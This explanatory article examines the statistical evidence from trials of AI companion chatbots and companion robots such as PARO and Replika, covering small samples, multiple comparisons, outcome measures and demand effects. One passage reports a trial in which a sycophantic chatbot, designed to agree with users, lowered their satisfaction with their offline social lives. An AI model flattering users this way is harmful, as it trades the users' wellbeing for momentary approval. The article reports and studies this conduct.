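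This is known as the winner's curse. The average across all the teams, including those that found nothing, would still be 0.2, so small studies are not biased in themselves. The exaggeration arises because journals are more likely to publish significant results and newspapers are more likely to report them. If a small trial finds a striking effect, a repeat of the trial will probably find a smaller one, even if the researchers did everything properly.

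### From one small PARO trial to the next

Two trials in Auckland show how an exaggerated effect can spread. In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013), Robinson, MacDonald, Kerse and Broadbent randomised 40 residents of a care facility to group sessions with PARO, a robotic seal, or to the home's normal activities. The sessions ran twice a week for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell significantly more in the PARO group. The comparison was fairly demanding because the other residents had bus trips, crafts, films and bingo, and sometimes the company of a live dog.

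With 20 people per group, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the observed d is above 0.6, so if PARO does reduce loneliness, the true effect is probably smaller than the one in this trial. *Can the companion robot Paro improve quality of life*, an ANZCTR trial registry entry that matches the study's design, lists quality of life as the primary outcome, with depression and loneliness among the secondary ones. The researchers submitted the entry retrospectively. If a product has no effect, three independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5% for a single test.

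Liang, Piroth and colleagues used the earlier trial's results on social behaviour to decide how many people they needed for *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia* (2017). Those results gave an expected effect of d = 1.15, well above the conventional threshold for a large effect, so they calculated that they needed only 13 people per group. They recruited 30 people with dementia, each paired with the relative or friend who cared for them, and assigned 15 pairs to PARO and 15 to standard care. They eventually analysed groups of 13 and 11 people, which gave them less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a medium effect.

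The people in the PARO group had half-hour group sessions at a day care centre two or three times a week for six weeks, and their own PARO at home. The main outcomes were cognition, agitation, depression and other psychiatric symptoms such as delusions, and none showed a benefit. At day care, the PARO group smiled in 82% of the observed intervals, compared with 57% for the other group, and talked to staff in 47%, compared with 26%. These were the only significant differences among the 11 behaviours observed (p = 0.043 and 0.042). If PARO had no effect and the 11 tests were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of getting two or more significant results. The differences are large enough to be worth testing again, but they are weak evidence on their own.

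During the six weeks with the robot, depression scores fell by 1.6 points in the PARO group and 3.4 in the comparison group. In the six weeks after the researchers took the robots away, scores rose from 4.77 to 7.77 in the PARO group and hardly changed in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that PARO may have been lifting people's mood and that its removal reversed the effect, but the smaller fall in the PARO group gives no sign of such a benefit. The data fit a harmful effect of taking PARO away about as well, and with so few people they also fit chance.

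Abbott and colleagues later combined the 2013 loneliness result with that of a trial of a robotic dog. Each trial had reported a significant benefit, but the combined effect was −0.51 with a 95% interval from −1.24 to 0.22, which includes both a very large reduction in loneliness and a small increase. The interval is wide partly because their method allows the true effect to differ between trials, and two trials are too few to estimate how much it differs. They also used unadjusted scores, which can discard some of the information in the original analyses. The combined result is a better guide to the uncertainty than two separate p-values below 0.05, though it doesn't show that robots fail to reduce loneliness.

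### Residents who share a home

The rule of thumb assumes that each person's score is independent of the others. People in the same care home share staff, routines and noise, so their scores tend to be similar. Adding a tenth resident from the same home therefore gives researchers less information than adding someone from a new home.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between homes rather than between residents of the same home. When researchers randomise whole homes with m residents each, they need more people by a factor called the design effect:

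design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The large PARO trial by Moyle and colleagues had 415 residents in 28 homes, or about 14.8 per home. If we assume an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 13.8 × 0.05 = 1.69, so the 415 residents provide as much information as 415 / 1.69 ≈ 245 independent people. The same number of residents from ten homes would have provided only as much information as about 137 independent people. Adding homes therefore helps more than adding residents to existing homes.

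The trial had 245 participants in three groups, or about 82 per group. With groups that size, a single unadjusted comparison can reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.44 or larger, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from the robotics.

Group sessions can cause a similar problem even when researchers randomise individuals. In both Auckland trials, residents passed one robot seal around a group, and one talkative person could have cheered up everyone in the room. The 40 residents in the 2013 trial therefore probably provided somewhat less information than 40 independent people would have. Studies of people who chat with a bot alone at home largely avoid this problem.

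### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

In a 2008 study by Marian Banks, Willoughby and William Banks, some nursing-home residents spent half an hour a week with Aibo, Sony's robotic dog, some with a living dog, and some with neither. After seven weeks, both groups with a dog or robot were less lonely than the group with neither, and there was "no statistical difference" between robot and dog, according to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008). The headline said the robot worked "as well as" a real dog.

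The study had 38 residents, or about 13 per group, so it could reliably detect a difference between the dogs only if it was about d = 1.1 or larger. Sparky, the living dog, could have been much better or much worse than Aibo, the robot, and the result would probably still have been "no statistical difference". There is stronger evidence that both dogs were better than no visits, but that comparison includes the effect of a human visitor, because Marian Banks brought the dogs in herself.

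Two reviews of research in care homes agree that this study had 42 residents but disagree about whether it was randomised. Abbott and colleagues list it as a randomised trial, while *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* classes it as non-randomised. The non-randomised label may be a mistake. The same review gives that label to an earlier trial of living dogs, *The effects of animal-assisted therapy on loneliness in an elderly population*, whose abstract says that residents were "randomized into three groups".

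The more recent *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* reached the opposite conclusion about Aibo. Its full title says that dogs "outperform" their robotic replicas as companions. But the study measured bonding rather than loneliness in 19 female psychology students, so it can't show what is best for a lonely nursing-home resident.

The claim that a chatbot relieves loneliness "on par" with a person, which *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* still makes in the 2026 journal version, has the same weakness. For its groups of 54 and 46 people, the rule of thumb becomes

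d = 2.80 × √(1/54 + 1/46) = 0.56

That is about 9 points on the study's loneliness scale, more than the 7-point fall that either conversation produced. If talking to a person had been twice as effective as talking to the chatbot, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers who want to show that two things work equally well need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then test whether the true difference is smaller than the margin in both directions by checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (A 90% interval is enough because they test each direction separately at the 5% level.) Because researchers start by assuming an important difference, rather than no difference as in an ordinary test, a small,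 imprecise study fails instead of passing by default.

In the chatbot experiment, the 90% interval for the difference between human and chatbot runs from about 6 points in the human's favour to 5 in the chatbot's. With an equivalence margin of 3 points, a little under half the benefit, the experiment would not have shown that the two were equivalent. It would have done so only with a margin of about 6 points, which is so wide that a chatbot with almost no effect could count as equal to a person. A team would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within d = 0.2 if the two really are equal.

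Null results for companions need the same scrutiny. Suppose 155 people complete a trial that compares a chatbot with word games, as Guingrich and Graziano's did, and are split evenly between the two. The trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or more, and would miss a true effect of d = 0.2 about three times out of four. A null result therefore wouldn't show that the chatbot made no difference. It also wouldn't show that the chatbot did no harm, because the trial could just as easily miss an increase in loneliness of the same size.

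A null result is informative when its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude effects that matter. Abbott and colleagues combined four PARO trials that measured depression and found an average effect of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.39, where positive values mean worse depression. An average improvement larger than about 0.2 is therefore unlikely. This is fairly good evidence against a medium benefit for depression, though individual residents may respond very differently.

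### Are small trials all that frail people allow?

Researchers who work with frail people can reasonably object that large samples are hard to recruit. Residents fall ill, some can't answer questionnaires, and others can't give consent themselves. Liang and colleagues lost four of their 30 pairs because someone's health got worse. Baxter and colleagues accept that larger samples may be impossible in therapeutic settings. Bartlett and colleagues say that an underpowered study can be justified if the people it needs are hard to recruit, but they also raise an ethical concern about asking vulnerable people to give their time to a study that may not be able to answer its question.

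The objection justifies running small trials, but it doesn't make their results more certain. Bartlett and colleagues ask researchers who can't recruit more people to explain why, report their study's statistical power and avoid strong claims. Researchers can also use several methods to get more information from the people available.

One way to study more people is to recruit from more places. Moyle and colleagues did this, so a large trial in this population is possible, though difficult and expensive. Teams that can't afford one could agree to use the same questionnaire and timetable, so that someone can later combine their results.

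Another option is to measure each person under both conditions, in a crossover trial. Each resident spends time with the robot and time with the alternative, in random order. The total number of people needed is about 15.7 × (1 − r) / d², where r is the correlation between a person's scores under the two conditions and d is the effect size. For a medium effect (d = 0.5) and a correlation of 0.7, a crossover trial needs 19 people, compared with 126 for a trial with two separate groups. By this standard, a 2013 crossover trial that compared PARO with a reading group was nearly large enough, with 18 residents. The design works only if the effects of the first condition wear off before the second begins, so it is better for studying mood during a session than lasting loneliness. A rise in depression after the robot leaves, like the one in the 30-pair trial, would distort the results of the next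 stage.

Researchers can also recruit fewer people if they adjust the final scores for how people scored at the start. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, adjustment multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r². Russell found a one-year correlation of 0.73 for the UCLA scale, which gives a multiplier of 0.47, so a trial looking for a medium effect would need about 30 people per group instead of 63. The earlier trial of living dogs used this kind of adjustment with three groups of 15. If its residents' scores had the same correlation, adjustment would have reduced the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect from about 1.0 to 0.7.

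Adjustment also corrects for chance differences between groups at the start, which are common when groups are small. Abbott and colleagues describe a PARO trial with 61 residents that reported a significant reduction in anxiety but didn't account for the comparison group being less anxious to begin with. Regression to the mean could have produced some of that reduction.

With these methods, a trial of a few dozen frail people can give a useful answer about a medium or large effect, but not a small one. Even with the adjustment for starting scores, detecting a d of 0.2 would take about 180 people per group, and more if the researchers randomised whole homes.

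## What was measured

Even a large trial with a fair comparison shows only that a measurement changed. The third premise is that this measurement reflects wellbeing. People use "improved wellbeing" for at least three different results: a better mood at the end of a session, better scores on an established questionnaire over several weeks, or users saying, when asked, that the product helped them.

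A mood rating can detect a pleasant fifteen minutes that a questionnaire about the past two weeks will mostly miss. Users who say a chatbot helped are making a judgement about cause, which requires them to compare the past month with the month they would have had without it.

### One trial with all three measures

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, collected all three kinds of result from 2,302 UK adults. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, while a comparison group talked to the same model about their hobbies. The team combined ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5, into one wellbeing score, which they measured before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later. In the last round they also asked, "Did the advice you followed make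 you feel better?"

Straight after the chat, the advice group's wellbeing was slightly worse than the hobbies group's, by 0.09 on the combined score. By the follow-up the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 in favour of hobbies to 0.04 in favour of advice. About three-quarters of the advice group said they had followed the advice, and they rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not.

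People who followed a chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies gave them the same one-point advantage, so that advantage doesn't prove the advice works, though a company that surveyed only its own customers could present it as proof. Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether doing so is better than not, and GPT-4o was not acting as a companion. The trial does show that people can rate an AI's advice favourably without it giving them any lasting advantage in wellbeing over small talk.

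Mood and scale scores can also give different results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that warmer chatbots improved people's mood after a session more than colder ones did, but had no detectable advantage on validated scales after four weeks.

### Replika against word games

The trial by Guingrich and Graziano is harder to interpret because Replika users' own verdicts did not match their scores. They randomly assigned 183 people to text with Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots, and both groups averaged about 6.6 days a week. 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

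Participants filled in the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and an 18-item Social Health Scale, with statements such as "I feel I belong in my community", on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. From day 7 they also rated how harmful or helpful the daily task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family or friends, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). They answered a further 22 items on how humanlike they found Replika or the games, for example whether it could feel pain or was conscious of itself.

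The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they judged the task. Within the Replika group, people who found the chatbot more humanlike said it had helped their social lives more. The correlation was 0.61 on day 7, 0.67 on day 14 and 0.71 on day 21, which is very strong for this kind of research. But their views of how humanlike it was did not correlate significantly with their social health scores. With 78 people, the trial could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more, so a weak correlation is possible, but one as strong as 0.6 is very unlikely.

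The correlations only show which Replika users gave more favourable assessments, so they don't establish that people who bond with a chatbot get on better with their friends. They also don't show that the assessments were favourable on average, and the average did not differ significantly from that for word games. The researchers did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so users who saw it as more humanlike may have differed in other ways.

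### Why verdicts and scores might disagree

The Social Health Scale may be too broad to detect a change in relationships, because it also covers people's spare time, self-understanding and handling of setbacks. If Replika improved someone's answer about relatives and their answer about friends by one point each, the average of the 18 items would rise by only 2/18, or 0.11 points on a seven-point scale.

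The analysis may have been even less sensitive. Guingrich and Graziano's hypothesis was about *changes* in social health, but the test they report used each person's average *level* over days 7, 14 and 21. That level depends heavily on the person's social life before the study. Adjusting for the day-1 score would give a better test, which other researchers can run because the data are public.

People may also have misjudged what Replika had done for them. They couldn't know how the three weeks would have gone without it, so they may have judged its effect by how much they liked it. Someone who believes a chatbot has feelings may also credit it for good experiences it didn't cause, such as an enjoyable weekend with their sister.

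The word games partly test this explanation. On day 7, players who saw the games as more humanlike also said the games had helped their social lives more (a correlation of 0.35). Games like Wordle are unlikely to have improved many friendships, so this suggests that some people give generous ratings to everything. But by day 21 the correlation was only 0.16 for the games, compared with 0.71 for Replika, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. General enthusiasm probably isn't the whole explanation, although the correlation for the games may also have been weak because players differed too little in how humanlike they found them.

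Replika may also have helped people in ways that neither questionnaire measured. For example, someone might use Replika to rehearse an awkward conversation and then handle the real one better, without feeling any different about their friendships in general. But if this had happened often, the Replika group should have given more favorable verdicts than the word-game group. Any such benefit was probably small, limited to some users, or offset by others who thought the chatbot had done harm.

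The trial can't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. Asking users' friends and relatives could help to tell the explanations apart. They should have noticed a change if Replika really improved some users' relationships with them, and no change if the users were mistaken.

### The more outcomes, the more false positives

Guingrich and Graziano did find one difference between the groups. Replika users scored higher on a three-item measure of the desire to connect. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.95 against 1.46 on day 7 and 1.94 against 1.49 on day 14. By day 21 the groups did not differ significantly.

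They describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the items are statements such as "I want or need support right now", which someone who feels abandoned would also agree with. The result could mean that Replika made people more sociable or that it left them needier.

It could also be chance. Comparing three scales on four days and two verdict scores on three days makes 18 comparisons. If a product has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive (a result that is significant only by luck) in k independent tests is

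1 − 0.95^k

About half of these false positives will favour the product. The table also gives the chance of at least one false positive in the product's favour, and the stricter threshold that would bring the overall risk back to about 5%.

| Independent tests | At least one false positive | At least one in the product's favour | Corrected threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
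| 5 | 23% | 12% | 0.01 |
| 11 | 43% | 24% | 0.0045 |
| 18 | 60% | 37% | 0.0028 |

Outcomes in a study are rarely independent. A person who is lonely on day 7 will probably be lonely on day 14 too, so the true risk of a false positive is between 5% and the figure in the table. Repeated surveys still add tests. For example, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of the wellbeing app Flourish that measured each outcome at weeks 2, 4 and 6.

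The last column shows the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Liang and colleagues' PARO trial tested 11 behaviours, so the corrected threshold is 0.0045. The two significant results had p-values just above 0.04, far above that threshold. The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. Researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold. In the PARO trial they would stop at the first comparison, so neither result would remain significant. Guingrich and Graziano used Holm for their correlations, but they mention no correction for the comparisons between groups, which is a further reason to treat the desire-to-connect result cautiously.

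Kirk and colleagues, who measured dozens of things, controlled the false discovery rate instead. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, not the chance of getting any at all. It suits an exploratory study, but some of the significant results may well be wrong.

Correcting for multiple outcomes makes real effects harder to detect. With 11 outcomes and the Bonferroni threshold, a trial needs about 70% more people to keep 80% power for each outcome. Researchers can avoid needing the larger sample by preregistering a single primary outcome, the one they will use to judge whether the product worked, and testing it at the uncorrected 5% threshold. They can still report the other outcomes as secondary. Guingrich and Graziano preregistered seven hypotheses, but none was that Replika would leave people less lonely than word games.

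A primary outcome also has to measure the kind of wellbeing the study claims to improve. A company could preregister "mood immediately after a chat", follow every statistical rule and still learn nothing about lasting wellbeing.

The choice of analysis can matter as much as the number of outcomes. For example, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an MIT Media Lab trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. The first version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that people who spoke to the chatbot ended up less lonely than people who typed, and that people who had to discuss personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

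The first analysis adjusted for how many minutes a day people used the chatbot, which was a weakness because the conditions themselves had affected usage. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the more expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference between groups that were comparable at the start.

Claims of harm depend just as much on the choice of measure. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection.

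### What most trials don't measure

Questionnaires about mood and loneliness don't measure other harms that may accompany a benefit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Some had a sycophantic chatbot, designed to agree with them and support their views, while others had a neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations. But they were less satisfied with their offline social lives, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20).

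People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, so measuring that time would not have revealed a problem. Researchers who recorded only the session ratings would have recommended the sycophantic chatbot. The drop in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

Preferences can also change while loneliness scores don't. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) went back to the MIT trial and looked at whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. After 28 days of personal conversations with ChatGPT, the preference for a human had fallen by 10.3% and the preference for an AI had risen by 11.6%. Among people who discussed impersonal topics, neither changed much. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) explains that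 participants answered separately about humans and AI, so the preference for one could rise without the other falling.

This may be an early sign of people withdrawing from their friends, and a trial that measured only loneliness would have missed it. But Shi and colleagues accept that stated preferences may not match behaviour, and personal issues were only one of several scenarios in the survey. For someone who has nobody to call, being more willing to talk to a chatbot could also be an improvement.

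A few researchers have measured dependence through behaviour. At the end of their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time, and 44% did. These people reported more sadness when conversations ended than those who skipped the goodbye (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale), which suggests that the goodbye reflects some attachment. But people said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots at similar rates on average, and some were probably being polite.

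Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued using Replika or playing the word games. Only 14 of 65 in the Replika group had, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. This is good evidence that three weeks of Replika is not especially habit-forming for people who are paid to try it, but people who seek out a companion themselves may respond differently.

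It is hard to measure whether talking to AI reduces the time people spend with others. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), a five-week study, asked participants whether AI was a primary source of social interaction for them, "reducing time spent with friends and family". Someone who talks mainly to AI but never saw much of their family has no clear way to answer. It is better to ask about the time itself, as *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did with 439 people first surveyed as Character.AI users about a year earlier. Those who used chatbots more intensively tended to spend less time with people in person. The researchers measured both at the same follow-up, so this doesn't show which led to the other, but a randomised trial that asked the same question could.

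Chatbot researchers also rarely ask anyone except the user. Trials of robots for people with dementia commonly use staff ratings and video recordings, partly because many residents can't fill in a questionnaire. A chatbot user's partner or close friend could report whether the user had become easier to talk to or had stopped returning calls. Such reports wouldn't be influenced by having enjoyed using the chatbot, but they have their own biases, since a partner who dislikes the idea of an AI companion may find fault with it.

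### What people know about their own wellbeing

Self-report is still a reasonable way to measure loneliness, which is the gap between the company people want and the company they have. An observer can count a nursing-home resident's visitors but can't see how many she wanted, or whether she likes the ones who come. If she says she is lonely and her son says she isn't, she is more likely to be right. The same applies to much of the WHO-5, because nobody else is better placed to say whether a person has felt cheerful. A trial that used step counts and phone records instead of questionnaires would miss much of what wellbeing means.

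People know more about how they feel than about why they feel that way. A Replika user can report that she is less lonely than she was last month. Whether Replika is the reason depends on how she would have felt without it, and her guess about that may be little better than that of someone who knows her. Researchers can avoid relying on such guesses by asking everyone in a randomised trial the same questions about how they feel, then comparing the groups to identify the cause.

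When researchers ask users whether a chatbot helped them, the wording of the question matters. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* asked users at the end of its week-long experiment "how helpful was the chatbot for decreasing your loneliness?", which assumes that their loneliness decreased. Guingrich and Graziano's scale, which runs from "very harmful" to "very helpful" with a neutral midpoint, is fairer. Users' answers can also suggest what to measure next. If many Replika users said that practising difficult conversations had helped them, a later trial could count how many of those conversations they went on to have and ask the other person how each one went.

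## Demand characteristics and expectations

The fourth premise is that participants' answers reflect their feelings rather than cues from the study. Drug trials guard against such cues by giving both groups identical-looking pills, so that nobody knows who has the real one. Chatbot trials can't fully do the same, because people know whether they have spent three weeks chatting with a companion.

### Four ways to get a better score

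In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include campus rumours, the recruitment advert, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself. Orne argued that most volunteers want the research to succeed and try to be good subjects, often without realising it. In one informal test, his team gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteers did. The test shows that volunteers can be very compliant, but it had only three or four people per group, too few to establish how typical this is.

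Suppose a man rates his loneliness at 40 out of 100 before talking to a chatbot and 30 afterwards, even though nothing the chatbot wrote made any difference. He may have guessed that the researchers wanted a lower number and given them one, which is a demand effect. He may have felt better because he believed the chatbot would help, as some patients do after taking a placebo. This is an expectancy effect. He may have felt embarrassed about the 40 and picked a more respectable number the second time, which is social desirability bias. Or he may have acted more cheerful because he knew that researchers would read the chat. Psychologists often call this reaction to being observed a Hawthorne effect.

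Only the expectancy effect changes how he feels. The others change what he writes down or how he behaves. (A researcher's attention can comfort people too, but a good active control provides the same attention.)

These effects can also bias results against the product. Someone who thinks it is sad to need a chatbot may play down how much it helped. Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because participants who realise what the researchers want may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

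### The cues in one session

The table follows an invented but ordinary session in which a student tries a companion chatbot at a university.

| Stage | What happens | What the student can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | It asks "Could an AI friend help you feel less alone?" | The study is about loneliness, and the researchers hope the answer is yes |
| First questionnaire | She rates how lonely she feels | This is the number that matters |
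| Assignment | She learns that she will get the chatbot | She is one of the people who should improve |
| Chat | The companion asks about her day and sympathises | It is there to give emotional support |
| Researcher returns | A friendly assistant asks how she got on with it | Somebody would be pleased to hear that it went well |
| Second questionnaire | She rates her loneliness again | The number should have changed |
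| Verdict | She rates how much the chatbot helped | It probably did help |
| Payment | She receives her fee, with more to come if she keeps chatting | She owes the researchers some goodwill |

Researchers can't easily disguise the purpose of a second questionnaire. Orne wrote that if they give a test twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

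Few studies contain every cue in the table. De Freitas and colleagues ran their experiments online, so their participants met no researcher, while Guingrich and Graziano interviewed theirs. In trials of robots for people with dementia, the residents may not guess the hypothesis, but the nurses who rate their agitation can see who has a robot and may hope that it helps.

Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the assignment itself is a cue. A decomposition by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, shows why:

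measured benefit = true benefit + demand effect in the companion group − demand effect in the comparison group

If both groups understate their loneliness equally, the two biases cancel. But suppose a companion truly lowers loneliness by 3 points, its users understate their loneliness by 4 points to please the researchers, and the comparison group understates it by 1. The trial will show a benefit of 6 points, twice the true benefit.

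The size of this error depends on how similar the study seems to participants in each group. People on a waitlist know they have received nothing, so they have little reason to report an improvement. People assigned to play Wordle have something to do, but may not see why it should affect their loneliness. Moyle and colleagues came closer to giving participants equal cues in the PARO trial, where assistants introduced the robotic seal with the same script whether it was switched on or off.

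### The same chatbot with a different story

Researchers can measure the effect of beliefs by giving everyone the same AI and changing what they believe about it. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes did this with 310 people in 2023, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*. Participants talked to a mental health companion for up to half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend, then rated it.

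Before the chat, each person read one of three descriptions of the AI, chosen at random. According to Scientific American, one group read that the AI was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

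Of the people who received the caring story, 88% believed it, as did 79% of those who received the neutral story, but only 44% of those warned that the chatbot was manipulative believed the warning. People who received the caring story also rated the chatbot as better at giving mental health advice, although it was the same chatbot. The stories had a larger effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, but this result is less certain because each of the six combinations of story and chatbot had only about 52 of the 310 participants.

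This is strong evidence that a description can change what people think of a companion. A company that introduces its product as caring, then surveys users about how caring and effective it is, will partly be measuring the effect of that introduction. But these ratings were of the chatbot, so they don't show whether describing it as caring made anyone less lonely. The higher ratings could come from a demand effect, an expectancy effect or both.

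The stories also changed the conversations. People who thought the AI was caring wrote to it more positively, it replied more positively, and the difference grew as the chat went on. With the manipulative story, the tone became more negative. Unlike a sugar pill, a chatbot responds to how its user behaves, so a user's optimism can produce a better conversation, which may actually help them. That makes it hard to separate the effect of belief from the effect of the AI.

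An experiment by Orne and a colleague also held the experience constant, but measured its effects on the participants themselves. Researchers had reported that people who spend hours cut off from light and sound develop strange symptoms. Orne suspected those studies' alarming preparations contributed. His participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group had signed release forms and had a red panic button, while the other had no button and believed they were the controls.

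On 13 of 14 measures, the panic-button group differed from the controls in the direction Orne had predicted. Six differences were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. Test scores can't show whether people felt distressed or only acted as they thought deprived people should. But the result is a reason for caution about companion trials that use a waitlist, because people may behave differently just from knowing they are controls.

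### Asking only afterwards

The usual remedy is to drop the first questionnaire, which removes the most obvious cue because participants have no earlier answer to improve on. De Freitas and colleagues did this in their last experiment, and the companion still outperformed the bot that refused to chat (d = 0.40).

Giving the control group a chatbot too doesn't make the cues equal. Someone who spends 15 minutes with a sympathetic companion called Jessie and then rates her loneliness can easily guess why the researchers are asking. Someone whose bot would only correct grammar and convert units doesn't get that clue, and might think the study is about frustration and that the researchers expect her to feel worse. The measured difference between the groups could include both reactions.

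Each participant saw only one of the bots, so to deliberately exaggerate the difference between the groups, people would have had to guess what the other group was doing. But they could still give a warm companion a generous score without knowing about the comparison.

Dropping the first questionnaire also has a drawback, because a trial that can't adjust for starting scores needs more participants. And the first questionnaire may bias results less than Orne feared. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) concluded from experiments on political opinions that researchers can largely dismiss the worry and should ask before and after whenever possible. But according to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, that advice rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. A trial of an AI companion could test for this bias by giving the first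 questionnaire to a random half of each group.

Researchers can also ask participants what they thought the study was about. Orne recommended starting with an open question, encouraging people to guess if they say they don't know, and using an interviewer who hasn't seen their results. Otherwise participants tend to claim not to know, because they suspect that knowing too much would spoil their data, and researchers readily believe them.

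He also proposed describing the whole procedure to people who never go through it and asking them to fill in the questionnaires as if they had. If people who have only read about Jessie report the same fall in loneliness as people who have talked to her, demand characteristics could explain the result. That wouldn't prove demand was the cause, since people may correctly predict that a pleasant chat will cheer them up.

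### Evidence that participants don't play along

Orne's account predicts that people who know the hypothesis will help to confirm it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated five well-known political science experiments, including one on whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy, and told randomly selected participants the expected result.

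Telling people the hypothesis didn't strengthen the results, even though it made them more likely to identify the hypothesis later (by 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey). The researchers also offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, the bonus increased the effect of the country being a democracy by 14 percentage points. In samples from a survey company, the bonus made no detectable difference.

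About a third of the people who received no information guessed the hypothesis anyway, so Mummolo and Peterson also checked whether such people inflate results. The effect in the next experiment was 6 percentage points larger among people who had guessed the purpose of the previous one, but this difference could have been due to chance. Even if all of it came from a wish to help, it would raise a typical effect only from about 18 points to 21. Mummolo and Peterson concluded that demand characteristics are unlikely to matter much except in studies of very small effects.

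Later experiments mostly agree. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of 2,254 participants the hypothesis and found no change in their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. One of the three experiments tested an intervention to change attitudes towards a group, which resembles a companion trial more than a political survey does. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a false result by pushing two groups in opposite directions. Across four standard economic experiments, they found no evidence, in the laboratory or online, that strong pushes could erase or reverse the true effect. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes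 that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

This evidence makes it unlikely that large effects in online companion studies are mostly politeness. Politeness is a greater concern for small effects and for studies in which participants meet the researchers. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues shifted responses in the expected direction by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31), though the effect varied a lot. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell by a similar amount, 0.20 standard deviations, during a chat. Cues in an ordinary study are usually subtler than a stated hypothesis, so demand probably doesn't explain all of that fall, but it could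 explain part of it.

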